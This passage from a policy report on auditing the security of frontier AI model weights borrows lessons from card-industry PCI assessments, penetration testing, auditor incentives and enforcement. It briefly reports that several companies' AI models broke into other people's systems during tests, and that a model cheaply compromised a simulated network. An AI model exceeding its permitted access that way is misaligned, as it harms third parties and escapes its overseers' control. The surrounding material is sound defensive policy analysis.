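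| Replay the logs | Access logs, alerts, network records | An unexplained read, a missing entry or an ignored alert |
| Attempt a copy | The live defences, with a dummy file | A copy that gets out, or an attempt that nobody notices |

This developer would fail on access and on monitoring. It could remove the 14 readers in an afternoon and ask for a retest, as a merchant would. For weights, though, the assessor should also report how long each fault lasted, because removing an account does not recover copies made with it. Cumberland and Holloway presented a finding for version 4.0 of the card standard that could serve this purpose, "in place with remediation". One of their examples was a company that had accidentally stored unencrypted card numbers and then fixed the problem.

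The assessor does not need to read the weights, so access is easier to arrange than it is for people who study the model itself. However, the material in the middle column of the table is also sensitive.

### What a sample can miss

An assessor can check 87 readers one at a time, but a big developer might have 1,000 accounts with some route to its weights. Card assessors often face larger numbers than that, and the PCI Security Standards Council lets them test a sample. They must choose it without influence from the company, include every type of system, and pick a different sample each year. If the company has no standard process for setting up its systems, the sample must be larger. The assessor must still cover every requirement, and the company must still protect all its systems.

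Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 accounts have permissions they shouldn't have, and the assessor checks 30 at random. That leaves 970 unchecked. The first faulty account is among the unchecked ones with a chance of 970 in 1,000. If it is, the next faulty account has a chance of 969 in 999, and so on through all ten:

970/1000 × 969/999 × … × 961/991 ≈ 0.74

The assessor therefore has about a 74% chance of missing all ten and about a 26% chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 300, the same calculation starts at 700/1000 and gives about a 3% chance of missing all ten, so the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97%.

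| Faulty accounts among 1,000 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 300 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 3% | 30% | 100% |

The bottom row matters more for weights, because an attacker needs only one faulty account to copy a model, and even a sample of 300 would miss a single faulty account 70% of the time. An assessor can learn a lot from a sample about whether a merchant generally manages its accounts well, since widespread carelessness will show up in it. But an assessor who found one of the ten faulty accounts would have to extend the search to catch the other nine.

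The Council encourages assessors to test everything when software can do it quickly, and a developer is well suited to this. Its thousands of accelerators are likely to run a few standard configurations, and a few central systems probably control most of the permissions. A script could compare 1,000 accounts with 1,000 approvals in minutes. Testing everything is harder at a retailer with 2,000 shops, because checking a card terminal for tampering may require a visit to the shop. A developer's research teams sometimes build their own unusual systems, which would need separate checks.

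The table's 100% figure applies only if the script can read every account and detect a fault. The script can't determine whether a manager had a good reason to approve someone, so samples and interviews are still useful for questions of judgement. It also won't find an account on a system that the developer left off the inventory, so the search for undeclared copies needs someone who is free to look outside that inventory.

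### Testing by attack

The checks described so far mostly test controls one at a time, but a thief needs only one route past them. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks and other financial institutions by imitating the people most likely to attack them.

Specialists first study which groups might target the bank and how those groups work. Testers then spend weeks or months using the same methods against the bank's live systems to try to reach agreed targets. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real attack. There is no pass mark, but afterwards the testers and security staff go through what happened together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

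A card penetration test is usually narrower. It covers the cardholder data environment and its boundary, the defenders may know about it in advance, and it need not imitate any particular attacker. For model weights, a TIBER-style team could try to reach the dummy file. It might start with a contractor's login, find a forgotten service that accepts that login, and use it to reach the store. A checklist assessor could examine the login, the service and the store separately, find that each follows its own rules, and not notice that together they give an attacker a way in.

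A failed attack is harder to interpret. Suppose a way in exists, and a good team has a 40% chance of finding it in the time allowed. Two teams working independently would both miss it 36% of the time. Hired testers also obey the law. They won't threaten an engineer's family or spend five years placing a colleague in the company, though a state might do either. A developer that survives such a test has shown that it can stop that team, with those methods, for that long. This is still far better evidence than a completed checklist that the developer can resist a skilled attacker, although the checklist covers everything, including the systems the attackers never tried.

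AI could make attack tests much cheaper to repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network at a median cost of $168, so a developer could probably afford to have a model attack a replica of its own network every week. The replica would lack the real network's staff and perhaps its accidental faults, so human testers would still need to attack the real one from time to time. The developer would also have to keep the attacking model inside the replica, since several companies' models got into other people's systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

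### When the assessor becomes a target

After testing the invented store, the assessor has the names of everyone who can read the weights, a list of alarms that nobody answers, and a good idea of how much a thief could copy before anyone noticed. A foreign agency that can't get into the developer's systems might try the assessor's laptop instead. If one firm audits five developers, its files could be more useful to a spy than those of any single developer.

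The card regime relies on each assessor firm's agreement with the Council to keep client information confidential and protect it with safeguards that match accepted industry practice. This seems adequate against card thieves, but ordinary practice at a consultancy would be well below the security a developer is supposed to achieve against a state.

One alternative is for the assessor to take nothing away. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors work in secure reading rooms, like those used in intelligence and the nuclear industry, where they can see everything. Visitors hand over their phones, the walls block sound and radio signals, and guards control the door. A less strict version is a laptop that has no usable ports and only connects to the developer's systems, so data reaches the auditor only through the screen.

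Volkov and his co-authors were responding to two leaks, of a Mistral model in January 2024 and of Meta's LLaMA the year before. Both happened after the companies had shared the models with outsiders, though neither leak came from an audit. Volkov's group worried that developers would react by letting auditors only send questions to a model, which is too little access for a thorough audit. Their proposal is an opinion piece and leaves the costs for later work.

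A reading room would protect weights better than knowledge of the defences, because nobody can memorise 2 terabytes, but an assessor can easily remember that a certain alarm doesn't work. The room reduces the number of files in circulation, but the developer still has to trust the assessor. It also leaves the assessor's notes in the developer's building, where somebody might alter them. As a simple precaution, the assessor could take away a hash of each file. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.

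Another approach is to match access to the task. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out three tiers of access for outsiders who test models. The report comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts and had support from Google.

- **AL1 (black-box):** the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers.
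- **AL2 (grey-box):** the evaluator also gets a partial view of the model's internals, and may be able to train it further.
- **AL3 (white-box):** the evaluator can see everything, including the weights and the training data.

The report rates permission to read a model's internals as carrying a high risk of theft. It rates access to the computing infrastructure as carrying only a medium risk of theft, but a high risk that someone steals the evaluator's login or keeps using it after the work ends. A weight auditor would mostly need infrastructure access, to look at servers, settings and logs. The most relevant safeguards on the report's list are therefore logins that expire automatically, hardware security keys, recorded sessions, and a check of the evaluator's own security before the work begins.

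The same idea can limit who sees the results. Under the card rules, a service provider may remove confidential details from its Report on Compliance before showing parts of it to customers. An AI developer could likewise give customers a version without names, network addresses or working attack routes, and let its board and perhaps a regulator read the full text on site. The customer version should still list every requirement that the developer failed or the assessor did not test, so that the developer can't use redaction to hide bad results.

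### Four levels of assurance

How much access an auditor needs depends on how sure the reader wants to be of the auditor's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security. Unlike RAND's security levels, which describe the attacker that a developer can stop, AALs describe how far to trust the auditor's conclusion. An audit at a high AAL could therefore still find that a developer's security is poor.

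| Level | Time and typical access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to the model, selected documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of key models, sample logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
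| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

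The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A card assessment would probably sit near AAL-2. Card assessors check the company's claims against direct evidence, but they rely on samples and mostly assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. That assumption is reasonable for a shop that has forgotten about card numbers in an old spreadsheet, but riskier for a developer that needs a certificate to win a government contract and would be embarrassed if the assessor found a copy of its weights on a research server.

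Moving up the four levels gives the auditor more access to both the model and the company. A weight audit could separate the two, because an auditor of weight security needs to see a great deal of the company and hardly any of the model. The most useful part of AAL-3 to borrow is the authority to examine any system, because an undeclared copy will be somewhere the developer did not offer to show. The auditor could have that authority without any right to open the weights, which would also be easier for the developer to accept.

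A developer might still refuse some requests. Brundage and colleagues say that if it refuses without adequate justification, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Independent mediators would settle disputes quickly so that the developer could not stall the audit.

### Yearly and continuous checks

The card standard sets different intervals for different tasks. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, companies must conduct daily reviews of logs from systems that handle card data, but may review a print server's logs less often if a risk analysis supports it. A company that misses a deadline can still pass if it caught the lapse through its own procedures, found the cause and completed the task. The assessor usually visits once a year and has to reconstruct the other months from records.

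Brundage and colleagues would set the interval between a developer's audits by how fast the things being audited change. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and general security, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. Each certificate would state the conditions it depended on, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if they changed. A certificate for the invented weight store might depend on the list of readers, the outbound speed limit and the sites that hold copies. If the developer sent the model to a new partner, the certificate would need to be reviewed that week.

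How often someone needs to check for theft depends on how quickly a thief could finish copying the weights. The copying times below come from the earlier 2-terabyte example.

| Speed of the outbound link | Time to copy the model | Share a thief could take between monthly checks | Share between daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Mbit/s | about a year | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | all of it | 5% |
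| 200 megabytes a second | under 3 hours | all of it | all of it |

With the slowest link, even a monthly check would catch a thief long before the copy was complete, if it could recognise the theft. A yearly check would come too late, or nearly so. With the fastest link, even a daily report would not help, so the system would have to block the transfer automatically. A developer with a strict speed limit could therefore monitor less often, but the assessor would need to be especially sure that the limit worked.

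Continuous monitoring also brings back the access problem, because a permanent connection between the auditor and the developer's network gives attackers one more route in. The developer could send the results of its checks out through a one-way link called a data diode, which would let the auditor see that an alarm had gone off without giving anyone at the auditor's end a way in.

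## How assessors are licensed, paid and disciplined

The PCI Council decides who may work as a card assessor, but the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. The Council tries to keep assessors honest through qualification requirements, disclosure rules and reviews of finished reports. An auditor of model-weight security would depend on its clients in the same way, and probably more heavily, because so few companies develop frontier models.

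### Qualifying as an assessor

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) sets separate conditions for firms and for their staff. A later version made mostly small wording changes, according to the council's *Updates Made to Qualified Security Assessor Program* (2023).

A firm needs a dedicated security practice, two recent client references, and experience equal to at least one year or three separate security audits. It pays a fee for each region or country it wants to work in and may not assess anyone elsewhere. It must also carry several kinds of insurance, including at least $2 million of cover for professional errors and cyber incidents.

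A fully qualified employee needs a year's experience in each of five areas: application security, information systems security, network security, auditing and risk assessment. These years may overlap. The employee also needs two professional certificates, one in security and one in auditing, and must pass the PCI Security Standards Council's exam. The Council's *Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) Qualification* page describes a closed-book test of 60 multiple-choice questions in 90 minutes, with a pass mark of 75%.

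That exam does not require candidates to find a fault in a working system. The security firm Anitian complained in *The Failure of the PCI-DSS?* that the training covered the standard and hardly tested technical skill. The Council relies on candidates' certificates and work history as evidence of that skill. An imitation weight store with planted faults could also serve as the licensing exam for weight auditors.

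Firms and employees requalify every year. They pay again, and employees take more training and show that their certificates are still valid.

The total number of assessor firms is surprisingly hard to find. The PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the number of people trained across all its programmes (7,539), but no total for assessor firms. The German assessor firm usd AG said in *PCI DSS License Worldwide* (2025) that it was one of only 17 firms licensed to work everywhere. Many more have regional licences. In August 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council (2026) named 33 assessor companies to its advisory roundtable alone.

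### How the Council reviews their work

Before a firm issues a report, a qualified colleague who did not carry out the assessment must review it, including the choice of samples and any compensating controls. The firm keeps its evidence, such as screenshots, configuration files and interview notes, for at least three years. It must provide this evidence within 15 days of a written request from the Council, and its contracts with clients must allow it to do so. The Council may audit a firm at any time and can make the firm pay for a site visit.

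In these audits, the Council's staff read reports with confidential details removed, compare them with the evidence, and check that the firm follows its own quality manual. The rules do not require them to return to the merchant and inspect the firewall again. Staff could therefore catch an assessor who copied last year's report, but they might well miss one who carefully wrote up a weak test.

An overseer of weight auditors would need to take the same precautions as the auditors, such as reading the evidence on the developer's premises. The overseer's reviewers could also repeat some of the tests there.

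A firm whose work falls short may enter remediation, a form of probation. It signs an agreement, pays a fee, and appears in red on the Council's public list until its work improves. It can normally continue assessing clients during remediation. If it refuses remediation or fails to improve, the Council can revoke its licence. The firm then has 30 days to appeal, and if the revocation was about quality, it must wait two years before reapplying.

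The Council does not give a running total of these sanctions in its annual report, and few cases are known. In August 2011 it revoked the licence of Chief Security Officers, an Arizona firm. In its public statement on the decision, the PCI Security Standards Council (2011) said only that the firm had failed to meet the "high standard" for assessors. Bob Russo, the Council's general manager, would not give SC Media details, but he said that several other firms had been through remediation and that some had left the programme voluntarily (*PCI Council revokes company's QSA status*). A consultant at another assessor firm told SC Media he had not heard of any earlier revocation.

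The other well-known case involved Trustwave, one of the largest assessors. Digital Transactions' *PCI Council Puts Trustwave’s Payment-Software Assessment Practice ‘In Remediation’* reported that, of the 79 firms licensed to assess payment software, only Trustwave was then on probation. Its main card-security practice was unaffected. Neither Trustwave nor the Council gave a reason, and Trustwave said it was "business as usual" for clients.

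Clients can learn little about an assessor's quality from this system. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* expresses "full confidence" in every listed firm, including those in remediation, yet the Council's *Qualified Security Assessors* page says the Council does not endorse them. If a frontier developer's auditor went on probation, the developer's customers and any regulator would need to know what had gone wrong and whether it affected past certificates.

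### The client chooses and pays

The Council bans the most direct conflicts of interest. An assessment firm may not assess a company that it controls, that controls it, or that it has invested in. Neither side may offer gifts to win the work. Individual assessors must disclose possible conflicts to their employer when they join and every year afterwards.

An assessment firm may sell other services to the clients it assesses. It can sell a merchant a firewall, manage it, and then assess whether the merchant's firewalls meet the standard. The firm must disclose this in the Report on Compliance, use staff with no conflict of interest, and mention competing products when it recommends its own. The disclosure goes to the acquirer and perhaps a card brand, but most outsiders see only the short attestation. US law is stricter about financial audits. Since 2002 it has barred a listed company's auditor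 from selling the company many other services, partly because Enron's auditor had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

The qualification rules also do not stop a merchant from replacing an assessor that gave it a bad result. Suppose four out of five assessors would fail a merchant for a particular fault. A merchant that accepts the first verdict has a 20% chance of passing. If it can try up to three assessors, that chance rises to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Each attempt takes money and time, so a merchant is more likely to ask around first and hire a firm known to be lenient. Anitian, a security company, wrote of firms that treated weak assessments "as a competitive advantage", though this is one company's opinion of its industry.

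Client feedback can add to the pressure on assessors to be lenient. The PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to give every client a feedback form, and bad feedback can count against a firm when its licence comes up for renewal. The first of the Council's eight principles for assessors is to uphold the client's best interest. A client in a hurry for its certificate may complain about an assessor who finds a serious weakness, though a good client may be grateful. Card brands can also send feedback, and they have more reason to want strict assessments.

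Merchants have reason to hire a competent assessor, since a breach can cost them far more than the assessment. AI developers have less reason to, because most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine assessor firms to explain how they worked. They ranged from small specialists to PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon's security business. The commissioners voted 4–0 to issue the orders, which required sample assessments and details of how the firms dealt with clients and what else they sold them (FTC, 2016).

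The law firm Alston & Bird reported that the assessment firms had 45 days to reply to the orders, which asked about their revenue from assessments and the share of clients they found compliant. The orders also covered how the firms bid for the work and staffed it, according to the Data Protection Report (2016).

The answers could have shown whether firms that sold their clients more services also passed them more often. Pass rates alone would have been hard to interpret, because an honest assessor can fail a merchant and then pass it once it fixes the problems. Comparing each firm's first results with its final ones would have been more useful. But the FTC does not appear to have published any findings, so the best public evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a different industry.

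### Whether a victim can sue the assessor

*Merrick Bank v. Savvis* tested whether an assessor has to pay when a company it approved is breached. Merrick, an acquirer, agreed to hire CardSystems Solutions to process its merchants' payments only if CardSystems passed an assessment under Visa's security programme, the forerunner of PCI DSS. Savvis carried out the assessment and, according to the law firm Hunton, found that CardSystems had "implemented sufficient security solutions".

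According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, Savvis delivered its report in June 2004, Visa certified CardSystems, and Merrick signed the contract in July. In May 2005 CardSystems told Merrick about a breach that had exposed up to 40 million card records. Merrick said it had to pay the card brands about $16 million, which went to the banks that had lost money. Merrick sued Savvis in May 2008, according to InfoLawGroup's *Security Assessor Sued in CardSystems Breach* (2009).

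Merrick argued that CardSystems' weak firewalls, improper data storage and lack of encryption were "obvious failures" to meet Visa's rules, as quoted in American Banker's *Merrick Suit Against Savvis Advances*. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) analysed Merrick's two claims.

Merrick's first claim was negligence, for which it had to show that Savvis owed it a duty of care. This was difficult because Savvis had a contract with CardSystems but not with Merrick. A payments lawyer told The Green Sheet that Savvis might have owed a duty only to CardSystems. The second claim was negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means carelessly giving false information that someone else reasonably relies on. Merrick's position on this claim was unusually good because it had put off signing until the certificate arrived. A bank that had never heard of Savvis would find it much harder to show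 that it relied on the report.

The suit against Savvis got far enough that InfoLawGroup thought it might change the risks for the whole profession, but it does not seem to have produced a public ruling on liability. Assessors also approved Heartland and Target before their well-known breaches, so the question of whether assessors should be liable is still relevant.

To protect the Council from such losses, its 2021 agreement requires assessors to indemnify it and the card brands against claims arising from the assessor's negligence. The agreement generally gives outsiders no rights. Even a victim who won might not recover much, since Merrick's claim was eight times the $2 million of professional liability insurance that the Council now requires assessors to carry.

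The gap would be far wider for model weights. A small audit firm could not pay even a tenth of what a frontier model costs to train. Someone hurt by the stolen model years later would also have to trace the harm to the theft, and the theft to the auditor's mistake. A customer, lender or insurer that had asked to see the certificate before signing a contract would have a better case, much as Merrick did.

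Making auditors liable for everything would not help if insurers then refused to cover them. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, while keeping careless ones liable. In a weight audit, this could protect an auditor who carried out every required test but missed a new method of attack, but not one who skipped a required test.

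### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, certain factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. As in payment-card assessment, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

They worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years. Its main changes were:

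- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Other engineers returned to measure a random fifth of the readings again.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the re-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so it is unlikely that the old system had simply attracted worse auditors.

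The factories' average pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because each factory in the new system got all the changes at once. For example, an overseer that copied only the central pool and still let developers choose their auditors could not count on the same result.

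### What carries over to weight audits

The most transferable finding is that auditors who knew how to measure pollution still misreported it when the factory paid them, a problem that better training would not have fixed. The Council's rules for assessors cover qualifications and documents in detail but do not address the payment arrangement, so misreporting of this kind would probably go undetected.

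Re-checks would also work for some parts of a weight audit. A second team can count the people and programs able to read the weights, measure the speed of an outbound link, or try to copy the dummy file. If the first auditor reported 60 readers and the second finds 87 on the same day, at least one of them has made a mistake. Judgements are harder to re-check, because two honest auditors could disagree about, for example, whether a researcher had a good reason to hold a copy. Systems also change, so the second team would have to arrive soon after the first or work from a preserved record.

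The size of the penalty matters as well as the number of re-checks. Imagine that a false pass lets an auditor keep a client worth $1 million a year for three more years. If the overseer re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false pass, the auditor must expect to lose more than $15 million when caught for honesty to pay on financial grounds alone:

0.2 × $15 million = $3 million

Few small firms have $15 million to lose. If the overseer re-checks every audit, a loss of just over $3 million is enough. The overseer could not re-check every audit for thousands of merchants, but it could for five or six developers, at least for the tests that a second team can repeat quickly.

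Random assignment would work less well for AI developers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, and any qualified auditor could measure the smoke from most of them. With five developers and three or four capable audit firms, a developer could guess which firm it would get and might already do business with every one. Taking the choice away from the developer would still help, even if the overseer made each assignment by hand to avoid conflicts of interest.

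The factories cleaned up because a regulator could punish them. A more truthful report on a developer's security would do less good if nobody with power over the developer read it.

### A market with very few clients

A card assessor with 50 clients of similar size loses 2% of its income when one of them leaves. If five frontier developers each bought an audit costing $1 million a year, near the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for moderate assurance, the market would be worth $5 million. If three firms shared it, two might have two clients each and the third would have one. Offending a client could then cost either of the first two firms half its income and the third firm all of it.

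A large accounting or security company could easily survive losing a $1 million audit, but it might earn much more by selling the same developer tax advice, cloud migration or security tools. It would then depend on the developer for those sales, much as a small firm depends on the audit fee. An overseer could ban large firms from selling other services to developers they audit. To protect small firms, it could require multi-year contracts that the developer may not cancel because of a finding.

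Five developers could also support more auditing if the audits covered more than the protection of weights. Audit firms might also test models for dangerous abilities, audit cloud companies' data centres, or assess less advanced developers. Any of this work would make an auditor less dependent on one client, though a cloud company that rents machines to a developer may not be a separate client.

### Four ways to organise the work

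Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors and supervise them closely. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and special endorsements, so that a firm might qualify to audit information security but not model behaviour. They also want an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI body could revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

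The proposal goes well beyond the Council's independence rules. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm. A cooling-off period would apply to people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. The proposal calls for urgent work on finding an alternative to payment by the developer, but does not settle on one.

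The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August 2026 that the government assign verifiers to developers. This is closer to the Gujarat system, because developers would no longer choose their own verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed in June 2026 that government staff do the assessments, which would remove the audit fee as a source of pressure.

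Internal audit is the fourth option, and Mastercard already accepts it from certified Internal Security Assessors. The Treasury Institute's *Self-Assess Like a QSA?* (2011), written by an outside assessor, calls the ordinary self-assessment questionnaire the card industry's "honor system" and treats certified internal assessors as a step beyond it. Internal assessors lose their certificate if they leave the company.

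The table compares the four. The weaknesses are inferences from how each would work with only a few developers.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited firms with an overseer | The developer, within limits | Several firms can build up expertise and compete on quality | The developer may still prefer the gentlest accredited firm |
| Verifiers assigned by government | The government | A strict auditor need not fear that the client will replace it | There may be too few verifiers to avoid conflicts |
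| Government staff | The government | No fee from the client, and easier access to secret intelligence | Agencies may struggle to hire and keep the staff |
| Internal auditors | The developer | They know the systems and can check them all year | They work for the company they audit |

Government inspectors have a conflict of interest that the table leaves out. A government may want to buy a developer's models, or to use them in ways the developer resists, and having an inspector with access to every system would give the government a good deal of leverage. The developer might reasonably ask for limits on how the agency could use what its inspectors learned.

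The four could also share the work. Internal auditors are well placed to run the frequent checks, such as comparing the list of readers with the approvals every day. They should report to the board instead of the head of security, whose work they are judging. Each year, an overseer could assign an accredited outside firm to test those results and pay it from a levy on all the developers. Government staff could concentrate on attack tests based on secret intelligence, which a private firm would struggle to match.

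Under this arrangement, developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly, and no agency would have to hire a complete audit staff. No single developer could punish an auditor by hiring another one. Auditors would still not be fully independent, because developers would lobby over the levy and the overseer's rules.

### Finding and vetting the auditors

A weight auditor would need to understand training clusters, encryption hardware and the methods of foreign intelligence services. Few people know all three, and frontier developers are eager to hire them. A cooling-off period makes the shortage worse, because the people best able to audit a developer have often just left one. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would exclude fewer of them, although its competitors might object to showing their defences to someone who had recently worked for a rival.

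Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms could combine their specialists through subcontracting or joint teams. One firm might supply accelerator experts and another might supply former intelligence officers. The Council allows subcontracting only with its written consent for each worker. The same precaution would be sensible in audits of AI developers, since every extra firm involved could leak information.

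Beginners in the card regime can train as associate assessors. An associate needs a relevant degree or diploma, or two years' experience, and works under a mentor who may have no more than three associates at once. The mentor must have held a full licence for at least three years and led three assessments for three different clients in that time.

If AI auditing started with ten people qualified to mentor, they could train 30 associates, but none of those 30 could become mentors until at least three years after getting a full licence. The rule about three different clients would also be hard to meet, because the world may have only five or six clients. An accreditation body would have to count other experience, such as leading attack tests on banks or assessing military data centres.

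Vetting would need a bigger change. A card assessor's employer checks for criminal records going back at least five years, looks for new ones annually, and may also check employment and credit history. A serious conviction rules a candidate out, but a misdemeanour does not. These checks are a reasonable way to keep thieves out of a merchant's systems, but they would be much less likely to expose someone recruited by a foreign agency, who would probably have a clean record and excellent references.

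Government security clearances involve deeper checks on a person's foreign contacts, finances and private life, and can take many months. An audit firm would have to start vetting people long before winning its first contract, and a small firm might not be able to pay them while they waited. Clearances also tend to exclude foreigners, who make up a large part of the AI workforce. The accreditation body could reduce the cost by keeping a pool of people already vetted for any audit, and by reserving the deepest checks for those who would see how the defences work together. Auditors who only review staff training records, for example, could skip those checks because they do not need to know which alarms fail.

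## How the card brands enforce compliance

The PCI Council leaves enforcement to the card brands, which act through their contracts with the banks that handle merchants' payments.

### The chain of contracts

Visa's April 2024 rules require every member bank to ensure that its merchants comply with PCI DSS (Visa, 2024). The bank's contracts must state each merchant's security duties and its liability for failing to meet them, and must allow the bank or Visa to inspect the merchant. If a merchant does not comply, Visa charges the bank. The bank may absorb the charge or pass it on to the merchant, but it may not tell the merchant that Visa imposed the charge on the merchant.

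Acquiring banks normally pass the charge on to the merchant. Merchant agreements usually contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the bank's losses, and the bank can easily collect because it handles the merchant's card payments.

The indemnity must be worded to cover the charge. First Data, the payment processor for the Texas liquor store chain Spec's, withheld some of the chain's card takings after the brands imposed charges over a data breach. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* reports that a federal appeals court found that Spec's was not liable for the charges and that First Data had breached its contract by keeping the money. The court considered Spec's failure to meet PCI DSS too minor to excuse First Data.

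In another case that Manatt describes, the contract capped what the merchant had to pay but set a higher cap for "fees, fines or penalties". The court ruled that reimbursement to issuers was compensation for an injury, so the higher cap did not apply. Rulings like these leave the cost with a bank or processor further up the payment chain, which then has good reason to rewrite its contracts.

### Charges, demotion and exclusion

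The card brands' published rules are more complicated than the fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month that security firms often quote for breaking PCI DSS, usually without a source.

Visa's general schedule of charges covers its core rules, including the one on PCI DSS. It starts with a $1,000 case fee and a request for a plan to fix the problem. Larger charges begin when the bank misses a deadline. The last two rows of the table follow from Visa's rule that the monthly charge keeps rising by $25,000.

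| Time since the missed deadline | New charge | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $26,000 |
| 30 days | $50,000 | $76,000 |
| 90 days | $100,000 | $251,000 |
| 180 days | $175,000 | $701,000 |
| 360 days | $325,000 | $2,276,000 |

Suppose fixing the fault would cost a retailer $5 million. Ignoring it would cost about $2.3 million in the first year, but the total would pass $5 million after about 19 months and keep growing, so the retailer can't save money by putting off the work forever.

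Visa can depart from this schedule or waive a charge, and some of its programmes have their own schedules. If a bank fails to correct a violation that Visa considers significant, Visa can charge the bank between $50,000 and $1 million a month.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) counts violations in a calendar year instead of months. The maximum charge for a Level 1 or Level 2 merchant is $25,000 for the first violation and doubles each time, reaching $200,000 for the fourth, so four violations could cost up to $375,000.

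A merchant can also lose the right to assess itself after a breach. Mastercard may move any merchant with a confirmed breach into Level 1, whatever its size. The merchant has 180 days from the end of the forensic investigation to prove that it fully complies, and Mastercard does not grant extensions. A large merchant must use an outside assessor for this, even if it normally relies on a certified employee. Service providers get only 90 days.

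Visa charges extra when a company handles a breach badly. Under Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), a company has three days to report a suspected breach. If it misses that deadline or otherwise fails to cooperate, its bank may have to pay up to $100,000 per incident, though the charge for the smallest merchants starts at $5,000. Visa can add $10,000 a month if the forensic investigation of a large merchant takes more than four months.

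The breached company pays the forensic investigator, but the investigator must send its findings directly to Visa. The investigator also cannot have worked for the company in the past three years, including as its card assessor. If Visa rejects the report, it can demand a new investigation at the company's expense. A similar independence rule would make sense after a suspected theft of model weights, because the firm that had approved the developer's defences would be reluctant to find fault with them.

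Much more money is at stake once thieves use the stolen card numbers. The brands' recovery programmes charge the breached merchant's acquirer for part of the issuers' fraud losses and other costs, and pay the money to the issuers. InfoLawGroup's *Visa Phases Out the Account Data Compromise Recovery (ADCR) Process* (2013) describes how Visa replaced its US programme with a global one, and notes that Mastercard, Discover and American Express have similar programmes.

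The brands have adjusted these programmes several times. In 2015, according to Alston & Bird, Visa began basing repayments for issuers' operating costs on the issuer's size. Mastercard's *Account Data Compromise User Guide* (2017) provides for a cap on what a responsible bank must pay towards such costs. ABA Banking Journal's *MasterCard to Boost, Accelerate Reimbursements for Reissued Cards* (2015) reported that issuers could get higher repayments from 2016 if they agreed not to sue Mastercard or acquirers over that year's breaches.

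The harshest sanction is to stop a merchant from taking cards at all. Mastercard's rules allow this, and even allow expelling the acquirer. Mastercard also keeps a database of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and acquirers check it before signing a new merchant. A merchant that one acquirer drops for ignoring PCI DSS may therefore struggle to find another.

A card brand that cut off a big retailer would lose fees and annoy its cardholders, so the threat is probably more believable against a processor, whose merchants can move to a competitor. After the 2005 breach at the processor CardSystems, Visa and American Express said they would stop letting the company process their payments, and another company bought it within months.

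### Genesco v. Visa

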